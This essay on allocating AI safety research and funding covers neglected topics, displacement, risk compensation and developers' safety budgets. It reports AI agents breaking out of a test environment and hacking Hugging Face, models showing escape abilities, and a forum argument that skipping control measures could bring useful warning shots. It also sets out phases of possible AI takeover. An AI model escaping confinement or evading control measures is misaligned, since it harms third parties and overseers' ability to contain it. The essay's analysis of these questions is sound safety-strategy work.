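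Jensen and colleagues let *θ* be low or even negative, which allows for markets that reward safety. Their example is self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. A safer provider also benefits in Tsoy's model, but neither work measures what customers will pay for a safer AI model, so they show only that markets could reward safety. Better evidence would come from contracts that a company won or lost because of its safeguards, or from customers who switched providers after an incident. Fast growth at a company known for safety would not be enough, since customers may have preferred its models for other reasons.

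### Letting a rival go first

A company can also gain from a careless rival by waiting to see what goes wrong. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI product now or later. Releasing early wins a larger share of the market but may reveal that the technology is unsafe. Because the two products are built similarly, if one has a fault, the other is more likely to have one too.

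For a simple example, suppose the products are either both safe or both faulty. A safe market is worth 10 in each of two periods. Firms that enter together split it equally, while a firm that enters a period late gets 4 and leaves 6 for its rival. Releasing a faulty product costs a firm 12, after which it withdraws the product. If the rival releases its product now and the chance of a fault is *q*, the firm can expect

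- 10(1 − *q*) − 12*q* if it releases its own product now;
- 4(1 − *q*) if it waits and enters only if the rival's product proves safe.

Waiting is better than releasing early if *q* is above one-third. If *q* is 20%, the firm expects 5.6 from an early release and 3.2 from waiting. At 50%, it expects to lose 1 by releasing early and gain 2 by waiting. A firm with a careless rival therefore does better by being cautious when the danger is high and the reward for being first is modest.

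Firms can also test their products privately before release. Choi and colleagues find that when firms learn little from this testing, too few may release first, because each hopes to learn from the other. They also find that when firms learn more from testing than they would from a rival's experience, a rival's early release can make a firm more likely to release early too, because it has less to learn by waiting but would still lose customers. A developer deciding whether to hold back therefore needs to know how much it could learn from its rivals' mistakes and how many customers it would lose by waiting.

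## Estimating what others will neglect

Someone choosing a safety project that depends on others' neglect has to estimate what hundreds of people are working on, and many of them don't publish their work. The estimate also has to cover the years the project will take, since a topic that few people work on today may be crowded before the project produces anything.

### Counting papers

Published research is the easiest kind of effort to count. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on technical work that could make large-scale accidents or misuse less likely. They searched the companies' websites and a preprint server, counting papers from the server only if the first author worked at one of the three companies. They found 80 papers and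 put each in the category that fitted it best.

| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability (working out what a model computes internally) | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 |
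| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 |
| Control of untrusted AI systems | 0 |

Delaney and colleagues also asked what the companies stood to gain from each topic. They picked out three topics that had few or no papers and that they didn't expect companies to have much more reason to pursue in future:

- model organisms of misalignment, which are simple demonstrations of deception or other worrying behaviour that researchers can use to test remedies
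- multi-agent safety, which deals with the risks of AI systems interacting with one another
- safety by design, which means building systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs about how they will behave

They left control off this list, although it had no papers either. Control research looks for ways to stop a model from doing damage even if it is inclined to act against its developer's intentions. By 2025, Arb Research, a consultancy that reviews technical AI safety work every year, was listing OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the groups working on control. Anyone relying only on the paper count would have expected these companies to keep neglecting control.

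The forecast for model organisms looks weaker. The 2025 review describes new work on "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. This work is close to what Delaney and colleagues meant by model organisms. It quickly led to many studies, and at least one OpenAI researcher took part.

When the numbers are this small, a few papers can also change the ranking. Two more would have put model organisms level with honesty. Delaney and colleagues later corrected a coding error that had left some relevant papers out of the first version of the study.

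### What paper counts miss

Companies may keep safety research private because it would help competitors build better products, or because it would show attackers how to get around a defence. Sometimes research goes unpublished because nobody wants to take the time to write a paper. Delaney and colleagues point out that secrecy probably varies by topic, since interpretability research is fairly harmless to publish and some robustness research isn't.

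Unpublished studies could change the ranking of topics as well as the totals. If companies published 80% of their interpretability studies but only 25% of their robustness studies, the 19 interpretability papers in the table would represent about 24 studies, and the 10 robustness papers about 40.

Arb Research's review is broader. Its team processed every alignment preprint they could find, all the posts on a specialist forum and a year of Twitter, and spent about two hours on each entry. They left out security, misuse and policy, and they concede that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that someone can already write a paper about. A promising idea that nobody yet knows how to test will look neglected in any survey of this kind, even if several people are thinking about it.

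### Counting people

Staff counts include people who don't publish, but they depend heavily on who is considered a safety researcher. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the whole field has about 600 full-time technical staff and 500 non-technical staff. Yet Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on just one approach, "iterative alignment", or repeatedly adjusting a model's behaviour by training it on its own outputs.

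Most of those 500 belong to the teams that turn a raw model into a product. A funder who thinks their work also reduces catastrophic risk should count them all, but one who thinks it only makes chatbots more pleasant should count almost none. Olson's Bloomberg column used a narrower definition and found about 373 full-time safety staff at four leading developers in 2026, or 3.4% of their employees.

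Counts from several years can be used to project a field's size. The equivalent estimates for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff, so the technical field grew by about 26% a year and the non-technical field by about 71%. At those rates, there would be 1,200 technical and 2,500 non-technical staff by 2028. Someone starting a three-year policy project in 2025 should therefore have planned for a non-technical field five times its 2025 size. If returns are logarithmic, one more person would then be worth a fifth as much.

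Extrapolating from the field's past growth can easily go wrong. The updated model behind *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives higher estimates for earlier years than the previous version, so part of the apparent growth may come from better counting. Growth in the total is also weak evidence of growth in any one topic, because the field could double while every new recruit joined the three most popular approaches.

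### Money that hasn't arrived yet

Funding is harder to forecast than staff because much of the expected money belongs to people who can't yet spend it. In February 2026, a funding round valued Anthropic at $380 billion, and Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* described a coming wave of donations. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, it was worth about $1.5 trillion. A forecast of its employees' giving based on the February valuation would have been about a quarter of one based on November's.

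Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, explains where the money might come from. Three sources were together worth about $144 billion at the closing price on 23 November: a charitable fund to which Anthropic gave 5% of its shares, the shares that employees have pledged, and the company's matching contributions. That total excludes the seven founders' non-binding pledges of 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price.

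Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe expects AI wealth to create roughly $370 billion in charitable assets and perhaps $37–100 billion a year in spending. Only part of this will go to AI safety. To model how much, *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) starts from Ransohoff's estimate and allows for when donors can sell their shares, how quickly they give the money away, and which causes they choose.

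Future funding for AI safety depends on the share price, how quickly donors give, and how much of their giving goes to the field, all of which are uncertain. Employees' pledges and the matching contributions were worth about $70 billion at the 23 November price. If donors give away 5% of that each year and 1% of their giving goes to AI safety, the field gets $35 million a year. If both figures are 20%, it gets $2.8 billion a year, which is 80 times as much at the same share price.

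Donations may also be delayed. Most shareholders can't sell for up to 180 days after the offering, and the founders may have to wait a year. Donors can then put shares in donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that have no deadline for paying the money out. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* quotes Kumar Garg, who matches donors with scientific projects, warning that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". A project that needs money in January 2027 may therefore be neglected even if a similar project in 2029 is offered more than it can use.

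When an organisation expects more money later, a donor who can give now may do the most good by helping it hire managers and prepare to use that money. The risk is that the money never comes. In 2022, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX began making large grants, and people left their jobs to start AI safety organisations. Within months, the exchange collapsed and the money was gone.

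More money may also go to the same few groups. Leicht argues in *The Flood* that only a handful of groups in Washington are ready to spend donations on AI safety policy, and that most of them share a political strategy of waiting for a better deal from Congress while allying with labour unions and child-safety campaigners. When two members of Congress proposed national safety rules in exchange for overriding many state AI laws, prominent safety groups opposed the bill, and hardly any organisation was in a position to support it on safety grounds. Leicht liked the bill, so he isn't neutral, but a donor who shares his view would find support for such a deal neglected however much money AI policy attracts overall.

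Leicht recommends "uncorrelated bets", with separate organisations that can talk to different parties and candidates. These organisations need time to hire experienced staff and earn a reputation, so he wants future donors to announce what they would support before they have the money. The argument for concentrating the money is that a single well-funded coalition has a better chance of getting a law passed. Leicht doubts that extra money helps much once a coalition has persuaded some politicians to care. In a New York primary in 2026, rival groups spent enormous sums for and against a candidate known for supporting AI safety, and the original favourite won anyway.

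### Work that developers will do anyway

Developers' incentives can help forecast what they will neglect, since incentives change more slowly than a list of papers and apply to secret work too. Delaney and colleagues considered whether each topic would make a company's products more useful, improve its reputation or help it comply with regulations. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes a model better at answering requests and less likely to insult a customer, so a company has good reason to do this work even if it doesn't care about catastrophic risk. Rules requiring companies to explain automated decisions would encourage interpretability research.

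Incentives can differ within a topic. One way to improve human feedback is to have two copies of a model argue against each other while a person judges the debate. This might help people supervise systems that know more than they do, but it isn't ready to improve today's chatbots, so a company has less to gain from it for now.

Delaney and colleagues left the values of companies' staff and leaders out of their forecasts. All three companies began partly as attempts to reduce the risks of AI, but it is hard to predict which topics such motives would favour, and commercial pressure may weaken them. Leaving out these values probably makes the forecasts too pessimistic about topics that researchers find important or interesting, and could explain why work related to model organisms grew faster than expected.

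Incentives also change. Multi-agent safety had little commercial value when most customers used one chatbot at a time. If customers run large groups of AI agents that work together, failures between agents become product faults that developers will have a reason to fix. Developers may still neglect risks that arise between their own agents and another company's, because neither company can fix those alone.

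Developers can also tell outsiders what they don't plan to do. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* lists open problems suggested by members of its alignment team, many of which Anthropic wants solved but lacks the capacity to work on. In one respect this is better evidence than a count of published papers, because Anthropic also knows about its own unpublished research.

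The list overlaps with the most crowded topics in the 2024 count. Several of its problems concern supervising systems that outperform their supervisors. Delaney and colleagues counted such work under human feedback, which had 31 papers. For mechanistic interpretability, Anthropic refers readers to its own team's work and says there is plenty of room for *other* ways of understanding how models reach their answers. A busy topic can therefore contain neglected problems, which a count tends to miss because it needs broad categories.

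Anthropic describes the faithfulness of models' written reasoning (whether it reflects how they actually reached an answer) as important but underexplored. It also suggests looking for questions that a strong model understands and a weak one doesn't, and says it knows of nobody who has tried to detect such questions automatically.

Such a list soon goes out of date, partly because its readers start working on what it suggests. Arb Research's 2025 review names more than a dozen researchers and groups who work on monitoring written reasoning, some of them at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The list also reflects what Anthropic would find useful. For example, a regulator might value a method for checking a company's safety claims without its cooperation, but a developer might never ask for one.

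### Averaging over scenarios

Nobody can forecast developers' behaviour with certainty, so a funder has to compare projects across several possible futures. The value of a project is the sum, over all scenarios, of

probability of the scenario × marginal effect of the project in that scenario.

For example, a funder might be choosing between two measures. The first is a cheap monitoring system that any developer could install. It would cut the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points if developers otherwise neglected safety, but by nothing if they were careful, because they would already have something better. The second is an improved test for dangerous behaviour, which would cut the risk by 2 points if developers were neglectful and 1 point if they were careful. If *p* is the probability of neglect, the expected reductions are

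- monitoring system: 5*p*
- improved test: 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*.

The monitoring system is better when 5*p* exceeds 1 + *p*, which means *p* must be above 25%.

| Probability of neglect | Monitoring system | Improved test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 points | 1.10 points |
| 25% | 1.25 points | 1.25 points |
| 50% | 2.50 points | 1.50 points |

The funder doesn't have to know *p* precisely. If 10% and 50% seem equally plausible, the funder should use the average, 30%, where the monitoring system is slightly better (1.5 points against 1.3). Further research is worthwhile only if it could move that average below 25%.

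But the example assumes that neglectful developers would install the monitoring system. If the chance of that is *a*, the system is worth 5*ap*, and it is worth more than the test only when *p* is greater than 1 ÷ (5*a* − 1). With a 60% chance of adoption, the chance of neglect must be above 50%. With a 40% chance of adoption or less, the system is no better than the test even if neglect is certain. Measures for careless developers therefore have to be cheap and easy to use, or someone has to require them.

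*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) uses several scenarios of this kind, ordered by how hard developers and governments try to prevent AI systems from taking control. Greenblatt estimates the risk of a takeover at 7% in Plan A, where they try hardest, and 75% in Plan E, where hardly anyone tries. In Plan D, a small team inside a company gets limited computing power to reduce the risk.

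He recommends focusing on Plans C and D, even though Plan E is more dangerous. In Plan E, almost nobody is there to implement a technical safeguard, so the best thing to do is persuade people to care.

### Do researchers plan for developers who are too careful?

Some safety researchers think their colleagues spend too much time on methods that only a very cautious developer would use. They suggest that employees of AI companies can't easily admit how little delay their employers would accept, since that would make the companies look reckless. People outside the companies are reluctant to discuss partial measures that take little effort, because they don't want to make low standards seem acceptable. If so, researchers who rely on public discussion will underestimate *p*.

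The dispute often concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. A high-standard safety case might require strong evidence that a model isn't secretly working against its developer, and security that could withstand attacks by the most capable governments. Critics doubt that a company could do this within a few years without badly slowing its other work. In our example, high-standard safety cases would have a large effect when developers are careful and almost none when they aren't.

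Others think safety cases have wider uses. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* collects views from both sides. One group of researchers expects safety cases to help scientists, engineers and policymakers work together, even when the argument falls short of proof. Greenblatt accepts that safety cases with lower standards could influence companies, but expects the effect to be fairly small, especially at less responsible companies.

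OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a developer may accept more than trivial costs, at least once its own systems have caused trouble.

A forecast can also affect the outcome it describes. If risk is 30% when developers are neglectful and 10% when they are careful, a campaign that lowers the chance of neglect by 5 percentage points reduces the risk by 1 point. Researchers who publicly plan for neglect might raise that chance. They can limit this effect by describing a safeguard that needs few resources as a fallback and continuing to say what a careful developer should do.

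### When trial and error isn't enough

John Wentworth argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that people who want to prevent extinction from AI should concentrate on worlds where trial and error fails. Engineers usually build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. If this works for AI, he reasons, people will probably survive, so the worlds in which AI kills everyone are mostly those where this process fails.

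This is what we would expect from developers' incentives. They have a commercial reason to fix faults they can see, but much less reason to look for one that will stay hidden until it is too late to fix. According to Arb Research's review, iterative alignment has 500 or more staff and targets an "average" case, while control targets the worst case.

The weak point in Wentworth's argument is the inference from where the danger lies to where work will help. Suppose trial and error has a 70% chance of working, and the risk of catastrophe is 5% if it works and 60% if it fails. The two cases contribute 3.5 and 18 percentage points to the total risk, so 84% of the danger comes from worlds where trial and error fails.

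Even so, a project that removes 40% of the risk where trial and error works is worth 1.4 points, while one that removes 5% of the risk where trial and error fails is worth 0.9. The second project would have to remove about 8% of that risk to be equally good. It is hard to judge whether it can, because researchers who can't use trial and error get little feedback on their progress.

Another reply is that researchers can sometimes make trial and error possible. They can turn a problem that seems untestable into a puzzle with simplified cases, propose solutions and look for counterexamples. Interpretability tools may reveal faults that a model's behaviour would hide. Such work makes the dangerous worlds less likely, so it can be valuable without directly solving the hardest problem. Wentworth's conclusion is therefore a poor reason to avoid experiments, though it does give researchers good reason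 to ask whether a method would still work when mistakes are hidden or irreversible.

### Neglected because it is poor

Someone could predict perfectly which ideas others will neglect and still not know why. People may have looked at an idea and decided it wouldn't work.

How much this should worry a funder depends on how many people really considered the idea. Imagine a funder who gives it a 50% chance of being good. An expert who examined it would support it 30% of the time if it were good and 10% of the time if it were bad. If five experts examined it independently and all declined, the chance that it is good drops to

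0.7⁵ ÷ (0.7⁵ + 0.9⁵) ≈ 22%.

If only one of the five had examined the idea, the chance would be 44%, whether the other four had never heard of it or had trusted the first one's opinion. A funder can therefore learn a lot by asking people why they passed over an idea. "We tried it and it failed" should lower the estimate far more than "nobody would publish it".

Incentives also affect why work is neglected. Companies' lack of interest in multi-agent safety was weak evidence against it in 2024, because they had little to gain from it whether or not it worked. If a method would make products safer and more profitable, their lack of interest is stronger evidence against it.

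AE Studio, a software consultancy with an AI safety research team, has built a programme around "neglected approaches". It argues that talent and funding are concentrated on a few popular research agendas, while most possible directions remain unexplored. It had previously worked on brain-computer interfaces, and its first list of ten ideas drew heavily on neuroscience. One was to find out how the brain produces empathy and build something similar into AI systems. Each idea had to have a reasonable chance of helping, be underexplored by others, and suit AE Studio's skills. AE Studio also invited suggestions from outsiders and planned prizes for those that experts rated most promising.

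AE Studio provides researchers with engineers, managers and computing power so they can quickly find out which ideas work. It expects most to fail but hopes that one or two will matter a great deal. With 100 independent ideas that each have a 1% chance of being crucial, there is a 63% chance that at least one is. But the ideas may not be independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that none can work, perhaps because future AI systems will be too different from today's, and that otherwise each has an independent 2% chance of being crucial. Each idea still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance that at least one is crucial falls to 43%.

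The calculation also doesn't show that the ideas should be neglected. A hundred variations on popular methods might do better if each had a 2% chance. Neglected ideas have an advantage if nobody has tried the easiest experiments yet, or if popular methods are likely to fail together. AE Studio notes that fewer than one in ten alignment researchers expect current methods to solve alignment before AI matches human abilities. That is a reason to look for alternatives, but it doesn't show that any particular alternative is promising.

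AE Studio particularly wants methods that make models more capable as well as safer, so that developers will keep them as their systems improve. This would solve the adoption problem in the monitoring example, since even a careless developer would want such a method. But developers would also have a commercial reason to look for such methods themselves, and they have far more staff and computing power. AE Studio therefore needs to explain why developers would have missed a method it finds. Its background in neuroscience may explain this for ideas based on the brain, but is a less convincing explanation for ordinary changes to how models learn.

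Other people take some of the programme's work seriously. AE Studio's collaborators include researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, Princeton and Los Alamos National Laboratory. The technology press covered its finding that AI agents will reveal secrets when other agents offer to team up with them. That finding is in multi-agent safety, an area where the 2024 count included no company papers. Another project, GRAM, is designed to confine dangerous knowledge to parts of a model that its operator can switch off. A marketplace run by the US Defense Department's AI office has rated GRAM "awardable", which makes it eligible for a contract but doesn't mean that anyone has bought it.

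AE Studio's collaborators, press coverage and eligibility for contracts show that it can do credible research on unusual topics, but not that its way of choosing topics is better than choosing popular ones. To judge that, a funder would need to know how many ideas AE Studio has tried and dropped, what those ideas cost, and whether any developer now uses one of AE Studio's ideas that the developer would not have found by itself.

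## How developers and governments react to added safety work

If an outsider finds a safety method that a developer would have found a few months later, the outsider's work only makes the method available those few months sooner. The method may also change what the developer does next, because better safeguards can make a company willing to release a more powerful model. People who forecast what others will neglect usually treat those others' plans as fixed, so they miss both effects.

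### Displacement

Displacement is the part of one's effort that only replaces what others would have done anyway. If *d* is the displaced share, then

net effect = own effort × (1 − *d*).

For example, a charity might spend $1 million testing chatbots for harmful answers, and a developer might then cut $700,000 from its own testing. The charity would have added only $300,000 of testing, because 70% of its spending displaced the developer's. If the same $1 million went to a less commercial project and displaced only 10%, it would add $900,000 of work. For the two to be equally worthwhile, each dollar of added chatbot testing would have to do three times as much good as each dollar added to the other project.

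The September 2026 forum post that questioned funding work that companies have commercial reasons to do explains why *d* could be close to 100%. In its simplified model, a developer invests in safety to protect its brand and avoid accidents that lead to lawsuits or regulation. It keeps spending until another dollar on safety earns no more than another dollar on capabilities. If it would stop at $100 million and outsiders supply $20 million of the same work free, the developer spends $80 million and the total stays at $100 million. But if only 30% of the outside work has commercial use, the developer cuts its spending by only $6 million, and *d* is 30%.

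When outside safety work replaces work a developer would have funded, the developer can spend that money on something else. The post's author expects most of it to go to capabilities, but considers the harm small because safety budgets are small. A published result saves money for every company that uses it. Displacement does much less harm if the developer moves the freed staff to another safety problem, because they are still working on safety.

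The displaced share also depends on the kind of research. *When is AI safety research harmful* argues that highly theoretical research plausibly wouldn't happen otherwise, so it adds to the total, while empirical research makes less difference. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* observes that AI companies increasingly do safety work themselves rather than leaving it to universities. However, according to the forum post, companies had quite weak commercial incentives to work on the most extreme risks until recently, and funders probably haven't lost much to displacement so far.

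### The Hugging Face incident

Those incentives changed in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called it the first publicly known case of AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack by themselves. The agents took more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained them, and OpenAI didn't realise for several days that they were its own, according to the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*.

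According to the forum post, OpenAI's safety effort had failed to keep up with its models' growing abilities, and the incident gave all companies much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety and security. OpenAI's later pauses and its decision to rewrite its safety framework fit this account but don't prove it, because OpenAI also had evidence that its next model was dangerously good at hacking.

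If the account is right, the incident also changed what outsiders should fund. Work on better ways to confine AI agents might have been neglected in June. By September, any developer that feared being the next to lose control of its agents had a reason to pay for that work.

### Safety effort as a thermostat

The forum post describes a second equilibrium, which works like a thermostat. Warning signs make companies and governments more aware of the risk, so they put more effort into safety. Fewer warning signs then appear, awareness fades, and effort falls again. An outsider who prevents warning signs may therefore cause others to do less, even if nobody else was planning to do the same work.

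How much less depends on how strongly they react. Suppose developers contribute *e* units of effort, outsiders contribute *g*, and the number of warning signs is

100 − *e* − *g*.

If developers put in 4 units of effort for each warning sign, and there are 20 signs without outsiders, developers contribute 80 units. When outsiders add 10 units, the number of signs falls to 18 and developers cut back to 72 units. Total effort rises by only 2 units, so 80% of the outsiders' contribution is displaced. If developers put in *a* units for each sign, the displaced share is *a* ÷ (1 + *a*), which approaches 100% only if *a* is extremely large.

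Real reactions are also slow and uneven, as the post acknowledges. A government may take years to pass a law and then go too far or not far enough. Until others cut back their own safety work, the added work gives its full benefit.

Developers and governments adjust their safety efforts to the danger they can see. Work that leaves the number of warning signs unchanged, such as research on how to verify an international treaty or ambitious alignment methods for much more capable systems, doesn't change how much they do. But a method that merely teaches a model to hide its bad behaviour would make everyone relax while the danger remained.

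### Would more warning signs be good?

The forum post's author concludes that more warning signs would be welcome, because a big enough scare might lead governments to agree on a treaty. The post divides the future into three phases:

1. AI systems couldn't take over the world even if developers took no special measures to control them.
2. They could take over without such measures, but not with them.
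3. They could take over regardless, so people's safety depends on whether the systems want to.

Control measures prevent disaster in the second phase, but in the first they might only prevent useful scares, so the author would rather companies didn't install them yet. The author calls safety work that reduces warning signs slightly harmful at most, partly because small early incidents can also prompt work that prevents larger ones.

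A developer that followed this advice would have to know which phase it was in. Suppose that leaving out control measures raises the chance of a serious public incident from 20% to 30%. Suppose also that one such incident in four leads to good regulation, which lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Leaving out the measures then lowers that risk by an average of 0.1 × 0.25 × 10, or 0.25 points. But if the second phase has begun, leaving them out might raise the risk by 5 points. The developer should then install the measures unless it is more than 95% sure that it is still in the first phase, even before counting the harm from the incident itself. Installing and testing them also takes time, so the developer has a reason to start well before they are necessary.

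Warning signs don't reliably lead to action. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists several that attracted little attention in 2026. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT in a series of attacks on the Mexican government. By April there were clear signs that models could hack and break out of confinement. The security company Sysdig described JadePuffer, discovered on 1 July, as possibly the first documented attacker to run a ransomware operation with AI from start to finish, but even most people in AI policy missed that report. The Oman Observer adds that people find it easy to dismiss incidents that do no serious harm, and compares such incidents with the warnings that American intelligence agencies received before September 11.

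A better way to get more effort from developers is to make existing warning signs easier to see. In the example with 100 potential warning signs and no outside help, if developers learn of only half the signs that occur, they contribute about 67 units of effort and 33 signs occur. If better monitoring and public reporting reveal every sign, developers contribute 80 units and only 20 signs occur.

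The author also recommends funding policy advocacy, so that when an incident happens, someone can explain it to politicians and has a plan ready. This part of the argument seems stronger. With the incident rate still at 20%, advocacy that doubled the chance of good regulation from 25% to 50% would reduce the risk by 0.5 points, twice the gain from leaving out control measures. Without this preparation, governments might respond to a hacking incident with rules about hacking and ignore the possibility of losing control of AI systems.

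Technology companies can also respond to advocacy by spending more on lobbying. The author expects this to cancel only part of the benefit of advocacy, because lobbying has diminishing returns and the public distrusts technology companies. That is plausible but hard to measure, and both sides may end up spending heavily for little net gain.

### How a developer spends its safety budget

Commercial incentives and scares affect how much a developer will give up for safety, which Redwood Research calls the developer's safety budget. In its model, a developer can make a system safer only by making it less useful, for example by slowing its own work. An outsider can help by inventing safety techniques that sacrifice less usefulness or by persuading the developer to give up more.

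For example, a developer might be considering three measures and be willing to accept a 7% slowdown.

| Measure | Slowdown | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the model's actions | 2% | 2 points |
| Limiting what the model can access | 4% | 3 points |
| Longer testing before release | 8% | 4 points |

It chooses the first two, which reduce the risk by 5 points. If researchers halve the cost of every measure, it can afford all three and reduce the risk by 9 points. Doubling its budget to 14% would have the same effect.

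An outsider's choice among these should depend on which of Redwood Research's two kinds of developer it is trying to influence. The "rushed reasonable developer", which is racing a worse rival, is already making the trade-off that the outsider would make in its place, so pressing it to give up more would be a mistake. Safety techniques that need fewer resources help, and so does anything that gives it more time. Even making this developer better at capabilities research can lead it to do more safety work, since a company with a bigger lead can be more careful. Redwood Research expects that effect to be weaker than it looks, because advances soon leak to other companies through products, new hires, conversations and hacking.

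In the other case, "limited political will", a larger budget is valuable in itself. If the developer and the outsider disagree only about the facts, good evidence can increase the budget, and the developer may even be grateful for it. If they disagree about values, someone needs leverage to increase it. For example, employees might threaten to quit unless the company makes certain changes. A company willing to make concessions up to some overall limit can let the employees choose them, and they will choose the measures that reduce risk most within that limit.

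The model fails when the pressure comes from people with different ideas about safety. Suppose a regulator gives a company full credit for publishing a long test report but can't tell whether the company monitors its models. The company will write the report, but it will have no reason to monitor its models even if researchers halve the cost of monitoring.

In theory, a law could avoid this by setting a maximum risk and letting companies decide how to stay below it. Redwood Research doubts this would work because it expects the real risk to be higher than any government that understood it would accept, so a company could satisfy the law only by underestimating the risk. It therefore recommends judging measures partly by how hard it would be to get a company to adopt them. That depends on both cost and whether outsiders can understand the demand and check that the company has complied. Redwood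 Research has favoured control research partly because outsiders can check control measures more reliably than they can check whether a model's aims are good.

### Risk compensation

The developer with three measures kept its budget fixed when their cost fell. It could instead have kept the same safeguards and used the savings to move faster. It might also have built something more dangerous because the new safeguards made it feel safe. Taking more risk because a safeguard has made each risky act safer is called risk compensation. The best-known example is the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 argument that drivers largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously.

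Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, works out how far this could go with a single AI developer and no competitors. Let *C* be the capability of the system it deploys, measured by how much the developer benefits if nothing goes wrong. Let *S* be the amount of safety work that outsiders have done. A catastrophe is worth 0 to the developer, and life without the new system is worth *k*. If the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−*C*/*S*), the developer's expected payoff is

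(*C* + *k*) × e^(−*C*/*S*).

More capability makes the first factor larger and the second smaller. Differentiating with respect to *C* gives

e^(−*C*/*S*) × (1 − (*C* + *k*) ÷ *S*),

which is zero when *C* = *S* − *k*. The developer therefore deploys *S* − *k*, or nothing if *S* is less than *k*. Each extra unit of safety work beyond *k* leads it to deploy one more unit of capability, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe becomes

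e^(−(1 − *k*/*S*)).

If *k* is 0, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is always about 37%, so the developer's reaction exactly cancels the benefit of safety work. If *k* is positive, meaning that the developer prefers life without the system to a catastrophe, this chance falls as safety work increases. With very little safety work, such a developer deploys nothing and there is no danger. More safety work makes deployment worth the risk. Trammell points out that if planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes.

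Further safety work made flying much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly. Trammell accounts for this by putting a ceiling on useful capability. In the table, *k* is 10 and the ceiling is 30.

| Safety work | Capability deployed | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Chance if capability had stayed at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 37% |
| 20 | 10 | 61% | 61% |
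| 40 | 30 | 47% | 78% |
| 80 | 30 | 69% | 88% |
| 160 | 30 | 83% | 94% |

Safety work backfires until the developer reaches the ceiling, and after that it has its full effect. In practice, the benefits of capability probably level off gradually, in which case risk compensation cancels only part of the safety gain. For example, suppose *k* is 0 and a capability of *c* brings a benefit of *c* ÷ (1 + *c*), which is always less than 1. The developer does best when *c*(1 + *c*) = *S*. If *S* rises from 2 to 6, the developer raises *c* from 1 to 2, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe rises from 61% to 72%. It would have risen to 85% if the developer had kept *c* at 1.

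So the developer's reaction

- more than cancels the benefit if it prefers life without the system to a catastrophe and still has a lot to gain from more capability;
- exactly cancels it if it considers the two equally bad and benefits from capability without limit;
- cancels part of it if the gains from capability are levelling off;
- cancels none of it if the developer is already at the ceiling, if a law stops it from deploying more, or if it hasn't yet had time to react.

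These results assume that safety work makes every level of capability safer. A filter that works on today's models but fails on stronger ones gives a developer no reason to deploy the stronger ones.

Many studies in other fields have found little or no risk compensation, although it seems to be especially strong in NASCAR racing. Trammell suggests this is because racing drivers gain much more than ordinary drivers from going slightly faster. Studies can also miss reactions that take years. In AI, Trammell suggests that training models on human feedback may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable systems than they otherwise would have.

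A developer can respond to added safety work by speeding up only if fear of an accident was holding it back. If it was already going as fast as it could, the full benefit of the safety work remains. Most developers may have been going that fast until recently, but OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that at least one now sometimes holds back. Better safeguards could therefore let OpenAI resume training sooner, which might be reasonable but would offset some of the added safety.

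Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a model by Robert Trager and colleagues that adds competition. Companies may use a safety breakthrough to take more risks to outcompete rivals, so small improvements sometimes have no effect on total safety. Improvements reliably help once companies are at the limit of what they can build. This implies that safety research may be most useful to companies that don't care about safety, because they are already at that limit.

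Modeling Cooperation thinks a safety improvement is very unlikely to make the world more dangerous. In its model, that happens only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins the race. Trammell takes the possibility more seriously. Neither has measured how AI developers respond to safety improvements, so a funder can't assume the response will be small.

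A developer may also overestimate how much safety work has achieved. Suppose *k* is 0 and outsiders raise *S* from 10 to 11, but the developer believes *S* is now 15. The developer then increases capability from 10 to 15, and the true chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls from 37% to 26%. Research that shows where safeguards fail can prevent this mistake by making the developer more careful.

### When a weak rule makes AI less safe

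A government can limit some of these reactions by setting a minimum level of safety, but companies react to the minimum too. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* studies a product that two companies develop in turn. The maker of a general-purpose model chooses the model's initial safety level, *b*₀. A specialist company then adapts the model for a use such as medicine and can raise its safety to *b*₁. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies share the revenue. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

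With the simplest numbers and an equal split of the revenue, the two companies earn

- maker: *b*₁/2 − *b*₀²
- specialist: *b*₁/2 − (*b*₁ − *b*₀)².

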